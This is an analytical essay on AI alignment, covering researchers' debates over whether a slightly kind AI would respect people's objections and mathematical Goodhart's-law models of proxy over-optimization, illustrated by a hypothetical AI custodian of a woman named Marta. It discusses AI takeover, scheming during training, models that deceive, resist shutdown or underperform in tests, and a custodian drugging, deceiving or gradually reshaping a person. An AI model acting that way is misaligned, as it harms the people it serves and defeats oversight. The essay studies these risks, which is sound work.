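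Barnett argues that anyone could ask GPT-4 a question about human values and get a usable verdict, whereas an AI that merely understood those values might lie about them or keep silent. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes, or that the institute expected AIs to misunderstand people. Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting the right thing into the AI's preferences, which good prediction doesn't achieve by itself.

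In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith tries to link what an AI knows to what it wants. Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at the AI company Anthropic, was reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They compare AI training to natural selection, which favoured people who spread their genes but left them wanting food and sex. Carlsmith answers that evolution could never have aimed human desires at genetic fitness, because people had no such concept until recently. An AI has concepts like honesty and harmlessness early on, so later training can use them. He grants that an AI could understand these concepts without being moved by them, but he thinks having them early makes it more likely that its motives will be built from them. He also takes some comfort from how well fairly basic training methods have worked, including in situations the training didn't cover.

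Carlsmith calls a motive human-like if it is made from human concepts, whether or not any human has it. An AI that maximised paperclips or pleasure, as people understand them, would qualify. Early learning of human concepts is therefore a strong reason to doubt Yudkowsky's galaxy of molecular smiley faces, which are plainly not happy people. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that an AI would put people on a drug drip, because someone on a drip that worked would feel pleasure. Calm and contentment are human concepts too, and training could give an AI a motive to promote either of them as easily as flourishing, perhaps more easily.

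Not everyone rejects artificial bliss. In an earlier essay, *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith mentions that some of his friends hold values that would allow people to have ideal experiences inside experience machines, though he admits that his social circle is unusual. An AI that studied human opinion would find this view.

In the essay, Carlsmith mainly disputes the idea that any small error in an AI's values would ruin the future. Scott Alexander had observed that moral systems agree about ordinary matters such as theft and charity but diverge at the extremes, where utilitarianism might have people fill the universe with rats on heroin. Carlsmith asks why the same argument wouldn't condemn humans too. If slight differences in values are fatal under extreme optimisation, most people would also be dangerous to each other, as would a person whose values shifted a little after reading a book.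 He thinks the argument, as usually stated, proves too much, though he doesn't conclude that small errors are harmless. He also considers it unhelpful to focus on whether one would like the universe a given person or AI would build with unlimited power.

### What a model says and what it does

A model's statement that it would never sedate anyone shows that it can identify the right answer, but an AI that only wanted approval would say the same. A more informative test would be to have the model raise a welfare score, make it easy to do so by deceiving someone, and see whether it does when there is no sign that anyone is watching.

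Models' behaviour in tests already gives some reason for caution. Carlsmith notes that models have deceived people, resisted being shut down and deliberately underperformed, but mostly for reasons that people can recognise, such as being helpful, avoiding harm or finishing the task. He takes this as a sign that strange, inhuman goals haven't yet been the cause. This is less reassuring for Marta, because a custodian that forged her son's letters to keep her happy would also be deceiving her for a recognisable reason.

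Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI count every bad incident as evidence and ignore the good behaviour in between. A commenter on his essay replies that an AI interested only in reward would also behave well for as long as it couldn't escape control. Carlsmith is right that good behaviour is evidence, especially against the idea that models are so alien that they go wrong whenever conditions change. But it is weak evidence against the possibility that an AI behaves well only because it can tell it is powerless.

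### Refusing instead of maximising

Carlsmith's most important argument would hold even if AI motives turned out to be strange. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that a slightly wrong goal would lead to a nearly worthless world if a superintelligence pursued it without limit. He concludes that developers should build an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or taking over the world, rather than try to build one whose goals are fit to be pursued without limit.

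The relevant motives are about actions rather than long-term results. An AI with such a motive against lying checks whether its next action involves a lie and, if so, doesn't take it. It isn't trying to reduce the number of lies in the world, so it would refuse to lie now even if that meant telling five lies later.

Carlsmith thinks such motives can tolerate errors that would be disastrous in a goal. A roughly correct idea of a cat is usually enough to recognise one in an unusual photograph, but a search for the most cat-like image possible will find whatever is wrong with the idea and exaggerate it. He also imagines an AI that has learned "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. Such an AI could still be safe, provided the odd cases don't include the opportunities it actually gets to seize power.

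The same contrast applies to welfare. To maximise Marta's welfare, an AI would need a concept of welfare that stayed accurate even in the strange, extreme cases where Yudkowsky expects to find the highest scores. A crude idea of what is good for her could be enough for an AI that only refused to drug or deceive her, because it is easy to recognise that a letter in a dead man's name is a deception.

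Carlsmith acknowledges that this could fail. An AI that also has ambitious goals may look for a way to achieve them that its refusals don't rule out, a problem called the nearest unblocked strategy. It might avoid lying but still mislead Marta with carefully chosen truths, or build a second AI that had no objection to lying. Its old concept of a lie might also stop applying properly as it came to understand the world in new terms.

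Carlsmith's argument also depends on how much weight the AI gives to refusing. An AI that gives it too little will abandon the refusal when the stakes are high, while one that gives it absolute priority may become obsessed with the faintest chance that something it does will count as a lie. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a mistake, so he has to hope that developers can strike a balance. His argument gives no extra protection against an AI that schemes, which means behaving well in training so that it can seize power later. He agrees that alien motives can lead to scheming.

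Even if an AI isn't scheming, developers can safely test whether it refuses to take over only in situations where it has no real chance of succeeding. They then have to rely on it to refuse when it could succeed, when the temptation is greater and its options are less familiar. Carlsmith thinks they might narrow the gap between these situations by making an AI more capable only in settings where it can't go rogue, then testing it at that level before giving it more freedom. He is fairly hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which other safeguards could still contain. But relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down power over people "seems extremely dangerous" to him, and he wants researchers to find an alternative before anyone has to rely on that.

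A misaligned custodian's refusal to take over has already failed or never existed, but its other refusals might still hold. Carlsmith points out that, on the traditional argument, even an AI that kept perfectly to human ideals of honesty and virtue would take control if it had enough ways of doing so, and would choose an honest and virtuous one. A custodian like that wouldn't drug Marta or forge a letter from her son. It might still patiently and truthfully persuade her to expect less of her life, since people often do this to one another and seldom think it wrong.

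## The dispute over whether slight concern would respect what people want

In 2023 three AI safety researchers argued online about whether an AI with only a slight concern for people would respect what they want. Soares had argued in an essay that humans want other minds to get what they want, however strange those minds are, and that an AI wouldn't pick up this value automatically. Paul Christiano didn't dispute that. But he thought the essay also implied that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them for their atoms, and he disagreed. He still thought an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people.

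### Help that stops when someone objects

Christiano starts from how people treat creatures that have no power over them. He thinks humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting what such creatures want. People who care about cows care about the actual animals. They try to work out what the cows want, and avoid doing anything the cows would find crazy or perverse if they understood it. People do kill cows, but for something they value, not for a vanishingly small gain. A custodian that had finished taking over would gain almost nothing by harming Marta, so even a trace of this attitude might protect her.

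Christiano took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to such concern. Humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, devote at least a million times more, and he asks what makes them so unusual. Yudkowsky answered with a list of about ten accidents of human history. For example, people needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of them, and used empathy to predict one another. Christiano thinks a long list supports his own view, because if ten unrelated things each made people a little kinder, another process would probably have its own set of such causes. AI training has some obvious candidates, since developers train models to imitate people, many of them kind, and to behave in ways people like.

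He grants that evolution shaped human kindness while people were still fairly unintelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes clever. Kindness would eventually disappear if the training often made it a serious handicap, but a concern that uses a trillionth of an AI's resources is hardly a handicap.

One species is a small sample, and Christiano draws only a modest conclusion from it. He accepts that the chance of a slightly kind AI might be 50 per cent or somewhat lower, but he objects to putting it near zero.

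Slight concern might also do nothing for people. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research argued that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents will buy only peaches, rather than give 1 per cent of the pantry to apples. In the same way, an AI might mildly prefer a world with people in it and still never find that people were the best use of a planet. Greenblatt replied that he meant a concern strong enough to make the AI give up a billionth of its resources, however rich it became. Christiano defines kindness in much the same way, so both his argument and Greenblatt's depend on an AI that sets aside a small share for people. The commenter doubts that AIs trained by reinforcement would usually work like that.

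### Too many ways to satisfy a preference

Soares renamed Christiano's idea "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" had too many other connotations. Pseudokindness is an AI's slight concern for satisfying, in some sense, the preferences of existing weak agents. Soares conceded that if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to this in precisely the right way, people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubted that an AI would do it in that way.

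An AI might grant people's wishes, in which case only the most careful people would survive and do well. It might go by what people say they want, by what they choose, or by what they would want if they were wiser and knew more, which Soares calls their extrapolated volition. Babies also have preferences, and it isn't obvious whether an AI that satisfied a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. Soares accepts that an AI could work out how a thoughtful human would answer these questions, but he doubts that the AI's own concern would happen to follow that answer.

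He also denied that humans are pseudokind. He guessed that if they met a young alien civilisation, they would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than fulfil its desires. He might pay $5 for all the world's fish to get what they want, but not if the same $5 could give them what they want in a way that eventually led them to friendship as well. So even a custodian with only one unit to spend on Marta could spend it on its own improved version of her wishes, and a faint preference for that version would be enough to make it do so.

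Christiano thought this misdescribed ordinary people, who try something else when the person they are trying to help hates it. He imagined a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. Its members can talk, and their wants are about as consistent as humanity's. One hopes that the humans will leave them a trillionth of the universe and let them live as they like. Another is sure that the humans will have strong opinions about how the species should live, and will impose a change as bad as murder. Christiano found the second prediction implausible. He thought some utilitarians might impose such a change if they hadn't thought much about it, but he considered them unusual and believed most people would ask first.

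Christiano's slightly kind AI would count people's protest as a reason in itself to stop. This is a better defence against the dopamine drip than Loosemore's, in which protests were only evidence about what a goal meant.

### Consent one step at a time

Soares answered that he was picturing people whose preferences aren't very consistent, not people who hated the help. They would agree to every step and, with nobody checking, end up with an outcome they would have refused. He compared them to teenagers, who often have terrible philosophies and might commit to one permanently if they had the power.

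Suppose that after a bad Sunday with her son, Marta asks the custodian for something to help her sleep. A month later she accepts a small adjustment so that arguments with him stop upsetting her. It works, but the visits also matter less to her, and when her son suggests coming once a month, she agrees that would be easier. The custodian offers to make the empty Sundays more pleasant, and she accepts. Five years later she is deeply content and sees nobody. The custodian, which has never lied to her or overruled her, offers to reverse everything, and she sincerely declines.

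She is M₀ at the start and Mₙ after n changes. The custodian got M₀'s agreement to become M₁, then M₁'s agreement to become M₂, and so on, but it never asked M₀ whether she agreed to become Mₙ. She could easily have refused, because each change also altered the person who judged the next one. Part of what happened to her is what philosophers call adaptive preference, in which people lower their wishes to match what they can get, but the custodian also altered her directly.

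Showing M₀ the whole path in advance would deal with this case and take few resources. But always following M₀'s verdict would cause other problems. Many people live good lives that would have dismayed them at fifteen, and a custodian that bound everyone to their present wishes would stop people from outgrowing those wishes. A baby can't give a verdict at all. Soares thinks that getting this right requires something like extrapolated volition, and that AIs are much less likely to care about that than about preferences in some sense. Christiano thinks Soares is asking for too much, because the question was whether a slightly kind AI would do something that people consider as bad as death. He thinks everyday ideas of autonomy and self-determination are enough to prevent that.

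Another participant wondered why anyone worried about ruining the aliens wouldn't just leave them alone. Vladimir Nesov also took non-interference as the starting point for pseudokindness. He would treat people and their surroundings as a closed system and let it run. In his view, talk of satisfying preferences encourages intervention, because every unmet wish looks like wasted value. A custodian that kept strictly out of people's lives wouldn't manufacture contentment, but it also wouldn't stop people from manufacturing it in one another. A custodian that answered requests, as Marta's did, would already have intervened.

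The exchange moved Soares a little. He had expected most kinds of slight concern to still leave people dead, but by the end he gave somewhat more weight to an AI that kept existing people around and warped them in some direction it preferred. He thought Christiano's argument plausibly supported a chance of at least 1 in 1,000, and wasn't sure where he would settle. Manufactured contentment would be one example of such warping.

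### Concern for someone other than Marta

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were arguing, doubted that the concern would stay attached to real people. An AI at roughly human level might well value the preferences of creatures that exist. But he expects a far more powerful mind to find that idea incoherent, because "existing", "weak", "agent" and "preference" may all turn out to be confused concepts. He imagines someone from a pre-modern society hearing that future people will do nothing for the gods in the sky. The reason is that those future people no longer believe the word "gods" refers to anything they should care about, not that they have become callous.

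If an AI did care about something human-like, Habryka thinks it might find an idealised human much more worthy of kindness than the people who actually exist. He speculates that a language model's ideal might be a mind better than any person at producing internet text. He suspects that, after enough reflection, he might also give no special weight to creatures just because they were alive in 2022.

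Christiano read this as a prediction about what humans would do if they thought for a very long time, and didn't believe they would drop 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures. Greenblatt agreed. He expected most humans and most aliens to want to preserve anyone who preferred to go on existing, and many to make binding commitments before they had finished reflecting. Habryka replied that he wasn't predicting any particular change of heart. He thought the concept could break down in thousands of ways, few of which would give people what they want.

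Nobody can test this yet, but it weakens any inference from a young AI's human-sounding concern to what a superintelligence would do. Still, concern for particular individuals may be sturdier than concern for a category. Another commenter, who largely shared Habryka's view, said that most people wouldn't take their friends apart and reassemble them more pleasingly, even with godlike power. The commenter thought this was a special case, because over thousands of years badly treated people had pushed back and forced others to care for them better. Marta can't force a custodian to do anything.

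If Habryka is right, an AI devoted to an ideal human would have more reason to create that ideal than to keep Marta calm, so a drugged population isn't the most likely outcome. The AI might instead make something like the approving creatures in AI 2027.

### Preserving people with edits

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that AIs pick up preferences from whatever ideas appear in their training data. But for the sake of argument, they suppose that an AI acquires millions or billions of preferences, including one for "free people getting what they want", and devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to that one. They expect the AI's other preferences to distort it.

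Another page of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement illustrates the distortion with how people conserve nature. They campaign for pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out with little notice, and many would happily be rid of malarial mosquitoes. More money wouldn't make the wish to preserve nature any purer, and people with unlimited technology would probably want to change more of nature, because they finally could. An AI custodian could likewise devote enormous resources to humanity and use them to produce people without the mental states it disliked. If it disliked distress, the edited people would be content, and the AI might regard the work as conservation.

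People who place hope in a slightly kind AI often assume that its concern would be weak but would cover everything humans value. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would more probably leave some of those values out. An AI that held the full range of human values, at a billionth of the weight of its other goals, might leave Marta a small world that suited her. If it instead held only a few of those values, but held them strongly, it could leave her a lavish world that didn't suit her.

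They list some readings of the phrase about free people:

- The AI grants any wish within an energy budget, until someone wishes for humanity's destruction.
- It separates people so that they can't kill each other, then grants their wishes, and most of them ruin their own minds or lives.
- It satisfies spite and vengeance as readily as love.
- It governs by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
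- It lets people change, but steers the changes toward what it prefers.
- It counts all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.
- It moves everyone's mind into a simulation and leaves them alone, and whoever masters the simulation first rules it for ever.

They call these examples, not predictions, and think the real result would be much weirder if events took this path at all.

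Christiano's test rules out some of the readings. People would object to living apart from everyone they knew, to being moved into a simulation against their will, or to the morals of a distant century, and an AI that heeded objections would change course. But few people would object while their wishes were being granted, and they couldn't object to steering they hadn't noticed. These are also the two readings that most resemble manufactured contentment.

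### Whether caring usually includes listening

The disagreement is mostly about whether concern for a creature usually includes giving some weight to its objections. Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* argues that human niceness does (Clippy is an imagined AI that wants only paperclips). He says a nice agent gives other agents' preferences some weight in themselves, so aliens' not wanting to die is already a reason not to kill them. A nice agent also respects boundaries. He imagines a law-abiding sect whose members fill their garages with boxes of paperclips. Liberal neighbours would leave them alone even if they thought it a waste of a garage, whereas a strict utilitarian would want to use the space in a way that produced more happiness.

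By this standard, a custodian that wanted Marta to be as content as possible wouldn't be nice to her, because it would treat her kitchen as another garage to improve. But Carlsmith is describing human ethics at its better moments, and he doesn't claim that AIs would share it or that many kinds of mind would arrive at it.

People's treatment of animals gives Christiano less support than he suggests. One critic noted that humanity spends far more on meat, cheese and eggs than on protecting the animals they come from. Even devoted owners overrule their pets. A dog may struggle at the vet and still get its injection, because its owner loves it and thinks it doesn't understand. Christiano's imaginary species could explain itself, and so can Marta, which makes a difference. But a custodian might be further above her than she is above a dog. In the discussion of Greenblatt's notes, one commenter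 guessed that very advanced minds would respect people's agency more in the way that people respect the agency of trees.

Another commenter there suggested that an easily made fake might satisfy an AI's wish for living humans, as a plush toy can satisfy a wish for a pet. That depends on the wish, since the toy may satisfy a child who wants something soft to hold but not somebody who misses a particular dog. Christiano's argument works only if the AI's attachment to humans is like that person's attachment to the dog.

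Greenblatt expects that much of an AI's effort to keep people alive would come from a wish to give them what they actually want. He thinks a natural rule would be not to upload people (scan their brains and run them as software) if they would regard that as death and there is a better option. Keeping their bodies alive would take few extra resources. His critic replied that an AI could manoeuvre people into choosing between death, a modest life in their own bodies, and an upload with perhaps a thousand times the standard of living. The AI would then do what each person chose, though it had set the options itself. Most would choose the upload, but the critic called this ambiguous consent at best.

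After some of this discussion, Greenblatt estimated a roughly 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough about keeping people alive, for its own sake, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on it. He was more hopeful that someone else, such as aliens who cared about humans, would reward an AI for doing so. Soares, replying to him in 2025, still thought that any weak preferences AIs had about humans would probably get distorted, and that something other than existing people would probably satisfy those preferences best.

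A 2026 reply, *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, is gloomier about survival. Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because he thinks people would fight back instead of dying passively as AI industry spread. He would expect about 89 per cent of people to die if AIs took over. He also worries that a discovery in physics could overturn an AI's picture of the world and turn it against humanity, even if this did the AI great harm. That would be a sudden, violent form of the drift Habryka described. The dispute over slight concern matters to far fewer people on Levin's view than on Greenblatt's, because most would already be dead.

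### How much listening would be enough

A custodian can manufacture Marta's contentment against her will only if it ignores her objections or makes sure she has none, either by changing her or by keeping her ignorant. The table shows which of these methods a custodian could still use if it strictly followed each rule.

| The custodian won't act if Marta | Drug her by force | Forge her son's letters | Change her step by step, with her agreement |
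|---|---|---|---|
| (it ignores objections) | Open | Open | Open |
| objects now | Closed | Open, since she doesn't know | Open |
| would object if she knew what it was doing | Closed | Closed | Open, if she understands each step |
| would have objected at the start to where it leads | Closed | Closed | Closed, along with some ordinary growing up |

Christiano remarks that people avoid doing things to cows that the cows would find perverse if they understood them. This fits the rule against doing anything Marta would object to if she knew about it. That rule protects her more than listening to complaints would, and it would prevent both the drip and the letters. It would not rule out Soares's chain of small agreements.

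All three rules must be conditions on the custodian's actions. If it merely tried to minimise objections, it could alter Marta until she had none. Scoring an AI on its programmers' satisfaction creates the same problem. As conditions, the rules resemble the refusals Carlsmith hopes developers can train into AIs, and they could fail for the same reasons.

Current training probably most encourages the rule against acting when someone objects now. A user who tells a chatbot to stop will presumably rate it poorly if it carries on. Ratings encourage the stricter rules much less, because users may rate a chatbot highly if they never discover that it deceived them, or if they have gradually come to like what it led them to.

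## When pursuing a measure of welfare destroys welfare

Calming Marta with a drug doesn't improve her life, but it needn't make it worse. Pursuing a measure destroys welfare only if raising the measure takes something from people or damages them. Mathematicians have used two kinds of model to describe how this can happen. In one, the things people value compete for limited resources. In the other, the measure is the sum of the real goal and an error, and an optimizer picks whatever scores highest.

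### Goods that share a budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a human who cares about L features of the world and a robot whose proxy goal depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. A state of the world is defined by the amount of each feature. More of any feature is always better for the human but also uses more of a shared resource, so some states are impossible. Each feature also has a minimum amount. The robot changes the world step by step, passing only through possible states, to increase its proxy as much as it can.

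Theorem 1 shows that if a robot's changes settle down to a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its floor. To prove this, suppose the proxy leaves out friendship, and Marta's friendship is still above its floor when the robot finishes. The robot could take a little of that friendship away and use the resource this frees to increase a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the robot hadn't finished.

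In this model, disturbing something outside the proxy always helps the robot, because everything people value uses up resources that the robot could spend elsewhere. But Theorem 1 doesn't imply that people end up worse off than they started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the theorem unsurprising and say that the final state needn't be bad.

### Four goods

Suppose that four goods make up Marta's life: contentment (c), knowledge (k), freedom (f) and friendship (r). The total value of her life is their sum, and their squares share a budget of 100:

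U = c + k + f + r, where c² + k² + f² + r² ≤ 100 and no good can fall below 0.

Because of the squares, each extra unit of a good uses more of the budget than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same budget in their example of a website that recommends content, where the four goods include advertising revenue and community well-being. The best life for Marta has 5 units of each good, which uses the full budget of 100 and gives a total of 20. The table shows what happens if the custodian maximises the sum of only some of the goods.

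| Goods in the proxy | Amount of each | Amount of every other good | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contentment | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Any two | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Any three | 5.77 | 0 | 17.3 |
| All four | 5 | – | 20 |

Whether Marta loses anything depends on where she starts. Say she has 2 units of each good when the custodian takes over, for a total of 8. That uses 16 of the 100 units in the budget. A custodian that wants only contentment first uses the 84 spare units, which raises her contentment to about 9.4 and her total to 15.4. After that, it can increase her contentment only by taking from the other goods. At this point a little of the budget would produce nearly five times as much friendship as contentment, but the proxy doesn't include friendship. To add the last 0.6 units of contentment, the custodian takes away all 6 units of her other goods, and her total falls to 10.

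Marta still ends up slightly better off than she began, but she would have been much better off if the custodian had stopped early. Its work would have looked like a success for most of the process. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website example, value also rises, levels off and then falls quickly.

A larger budget wouldn't change the outcome for a strict maximiser. With 100 million units, contentment alone could reach 10,000. Letting Marta keep 5 units of each other good would lower that by less than 0.004, but the maximiser would still take them. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) accordingly describes the theorems as about the optimal use of resources. A rich custodian satisfied with a contentment of 9,999 would not need to take anything from her.

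### When the loss has no limit

The floor at zero limits how much Marta can lose. In real life, some goods can fall below zero. Believing something false can be worse than knowing nothing, and living among enemies is worse than living alone. Theorem 2 covers such cases under two conditions.

1. Take any level of utility u. The states that are possible and also worth at least u to the human must form a compact set, which here means a set that includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity. Loosely, if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than u.
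2. At least one feature outside the proxy must have a low enough floor.

If both conditions hold, pursuing any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility down to u or lower, however low u is. How low the floor must be depends on u and the proxy. The theorem also shows that if the first condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy can be pursued in a way that avoids this collapse.

The example of the four goods can show this with one change. Under the original rule, a friendship of −5 would use as much of the budget as a friendship of 5, because both squares are 25. Suppose instead that every unit below zero frees one unit of the budget, and that knowledge, freedom and friendship can each fall to −100. The custodian lowers all three to −100, which frees 300 units and lets contentment rise from 10 to 20. Marta's total becomes 20 − 300 = −280, and it would be lower still if the three goods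 could fall further.

The theorem doesn't show that human lives have floors like these, or that reaching them would free resources. With some goods, reaching the floor might do so. A custodian may find it easier to keep Marta misinformed than informed, and easier to confine her than to let her wander. But it is less clear how the custodian would benefit from surrounding her with enemies.

A commenter under *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post about a different model, thinks Theorem 1 may mislead people. The theorem assumes that no good can increase without using resources that another good needs, but in real life goods often support each other, as when friends make people happier. If half of each unit of friendship also counted toward Marta's contentment score, a custodian maximising the score would give her about 4.5 units of friendship, close to the ideal 5. She would still have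 no knowledge or freedom. The theorem therefore applies to goods that don't raise the score, and a good that does is partly protected as long as the custodian can't find a better substitute.

### How much a safe measure would have to contain

People can't list everything they care about, so it matters how complete a proxy has to be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, count the bits of information that a proxy carries about what its designers want. They compare two robots. An untrained one falls over and does no harm. A superintelligent one that pursues an arbitrary goal rearranges the world into something nobody wants. They class an outcome as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two. For a highly capable AI with a fixed goal about outcomes to stay above that threshold, they prove that

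bits needed ≥ D / p.

Here p is the chance that a capable AI, if it tried, could bring about the outcome that is easiest to reach on average. D compares the safety threshold with the value that arbitrary goals produce. If the threshold is 0.5 and arbitrary goals produce about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. The number is large because the AI needs a long list of acceptable outcomes in case most turn out to be impossible.

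The proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but human values are related. Anyone who learns that it is wrong to forge letters from a dead son has also learned something about forging letters from a dead daughter. Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of bits would still be enormous for an AI that generalised perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Language models generalise more widely than that, so developers would probably have to specify less than the bound implies.

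Their paper also contains a more hopeful theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information designers can convey, some proxy does better than an untrained system if the AI pursues it with limited power. Marta's life followed this pattern, improving until the custodian optimized too far. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find such a proxy or to know when to stop.

### A score made of goal and error

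In the statistical account, nothing has to compete for resources. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure M as the goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ.

Suppose M is the score Marta would have under some plan, and G is how good her life would really be. Manipulation, drugs and false records contribute to ξ because they change her score without improving her life. The model represents optimization as choosing among plans that score above a threshold m, and stronger optimization as raising m.

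In the mildest case, goal and error both follow the bell-shaped normal, or Gaussian, distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that for large m the expected goal is then approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m,

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, which is zero if they are unrelated. They state this for cases where a is larger than b. With variances of 4 and 1 and no covariance, the multiplier is 4/5, so the expected goal grows as about 0.8 of the score. A custodian that chased Marta's score would keep making her life better, and only about a fifth of the apparent gain would be false. If the covariance were 1, the multiplier would be 5/7, or about 0.71.

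Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possible results into four kinds.

| Result | What happens as selection on the measure becomes stricter |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The goal rises to its maximum, and the measure stays informative |
| Benign | The goal rises to its maximum, although its correlation with the measure shrinks to zero among the top scorers |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
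| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

The Gaussian case is benign. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more broadly, for any case in which further optimization harms the goal.

### Heavy tails

Pursuing an imperfect measure is less dangerous under normal distributions because extreme values become rare so quickly. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives the example of a value at least four standard deviations above average, which has less than a 1 per cent chance of being five or more above. A high score is therefore very unlikely to come from one enormous error, and typically combines a fairly large error with a fairly large real improvement.

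Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows. Suppose plans become ten times rarer with each extra point of real improvement, so that one plan in 100 million improves Marta's life by at least 8 points. Suppose errors become only four times rarer each time their size doubles, and one plan in 64 has an error of at least 8. Then almost every plan that scores above 8 will do so because of a large error, and will do little for her life.

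*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, then the goal's expected value returns to its original average as the selection threshold rises, and any improvement from gentler selection disappears. If the error is independent but its tail is light enough, and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's expected value instead grows without limit.

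Even a close correlation between measure and goal gives little protection against heavy tails. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule, narrowing the choice beyond the top 14 per cent of options can be counterproductive if the correlation is 0.99. Narrowing it to the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. A custodian that picked the best of a billion plans would be far more selective.

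Another commenter on the blog post that grew into Kwa and colleagues' paper objected to the word "catastrophic", because a goal that returns to its average has only gone back to where it started. One of the authors replied that the average could itself be terrible. Whether it is depends on which plans are averaged. If they are ordinary ways of running a town, Marta gets an ordinary life, but if they include everything a superintelligence might do to her, an average plan might well kill her.

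### When the biggest errors go with the worst lives

If the error in a measure is independent of the goal, selecting on the measure can waste all the custodian's effort, but it can't make the expected value of the goal worse than average. That can happen only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal's value is lower. In this case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection on the measure becomes stricter.

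A custodian might easily face a similar situation. Marta is easiest to deceive if she has no friends who might tell her the truth, and the drug that best prevents complaints might leave her barely conscious. If the methods that inflate her score the most also do the most damage to her life, a custodian that maximizes the score will choose the most damaging methods.

Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example, in which large errors are likely only when the goal is low. The goal averages 1 before selection. Requiring a score above 100 reduces the expected goal to about 0.0001 with one choice of tail, and to about 0.000001 with a lighter one. A lighter tail can therefore make the outcome worse, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine what will happen.

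Kwa and colleagues show that light tails don't guarantee safety either. In their counterexample, the goal is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when the goal is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the measure is perfectly accurate for very good and very bad lives and can be wrong only about middling ones. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling lives with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the expected goal tends to 0 as the score rises. It actually tends to 1, because a life near the top of the middling range needs slightly less error to reach a given score. If the error had been independent of the goal, the expected goal would have kept growing instead of levelling off. The worry about drugs is similar, because they might lift a mediocre life to a score that no accurately measured life could reach.

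### Whether faking can outdo improvement

In these terms, people who expect a custodian to manufacture contentment think that drugs and deception can raise a score further than real improvement can. An optimist could answer that a superintelligence could improve lives enormously by curing diseases, ending poverty and giving people time with those they love. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results support the optimist if the goal has the heavier tail, because the measure then tracks the goal very closely among the top scorers.

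Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, think a strong Goodhart effect is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Nobody can write the real goal as a formula, so nobody can work out in advance how heavy the tail of the error is, and the error can grow in any of the many respects the proxy ignores. But not knowing this is no evidence that the tail is heavy, so their conclusion has to depend on how many things the proxy ignores. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious. It notes that proxies don't always become harmful and that stronger optimization doesn't always hurt the goal, and it recommends testing a proxy under the pressures it will face in use.

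Kwa and colleagues tested two automated scorers of chatbot replies, and both seemed to have light tails. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an earlier study of such scorers, cautions that its findings may not hold once an AI can deliberately manipulate its score.

Marta's evening score complicates the comparison because it can't go above 10. If a good life and a drug can both produce a 10, neither has a longer tail than the other. The custodian's choice then depends on which produces top scores more reliably, as in the earlier example with invented prices.

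### A custodian that changes the people it scores

Both models assume that people stay the same while the world around them changes. A custodian that can alter Marta's brain, beliefs and wishes doesn't fit that assumption.

In the resource model, such a custodian might have less reason to take things from her. Suppose a drug raises her contentment to 6, and her brain can't feel any more. In the original example, this would use 36 units of the budget. The remaining 64 would be enough for about 4.6 units of each of the other goods, bringing the total to 19.9, almost the maximum. The custodian would gain nothing by taking those goods away or by providing them, so it might leave her with none.

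But the model also leaves out a reason to take these goods away. In the model, goods affect each other only by competing for the same budget, but in Marta's life they can also lower her spirits. Friendship sometimes means an argument on a Sunday, and knowledge would mean learning that her son was dead. Without drugs, the custodian needs her friends to keep her spirits up, so it has to accept the arguments. If it can keep her spirits up with drugs, her friends can only lower her score, and it would have a reason to remove them even if resources were unlimited.

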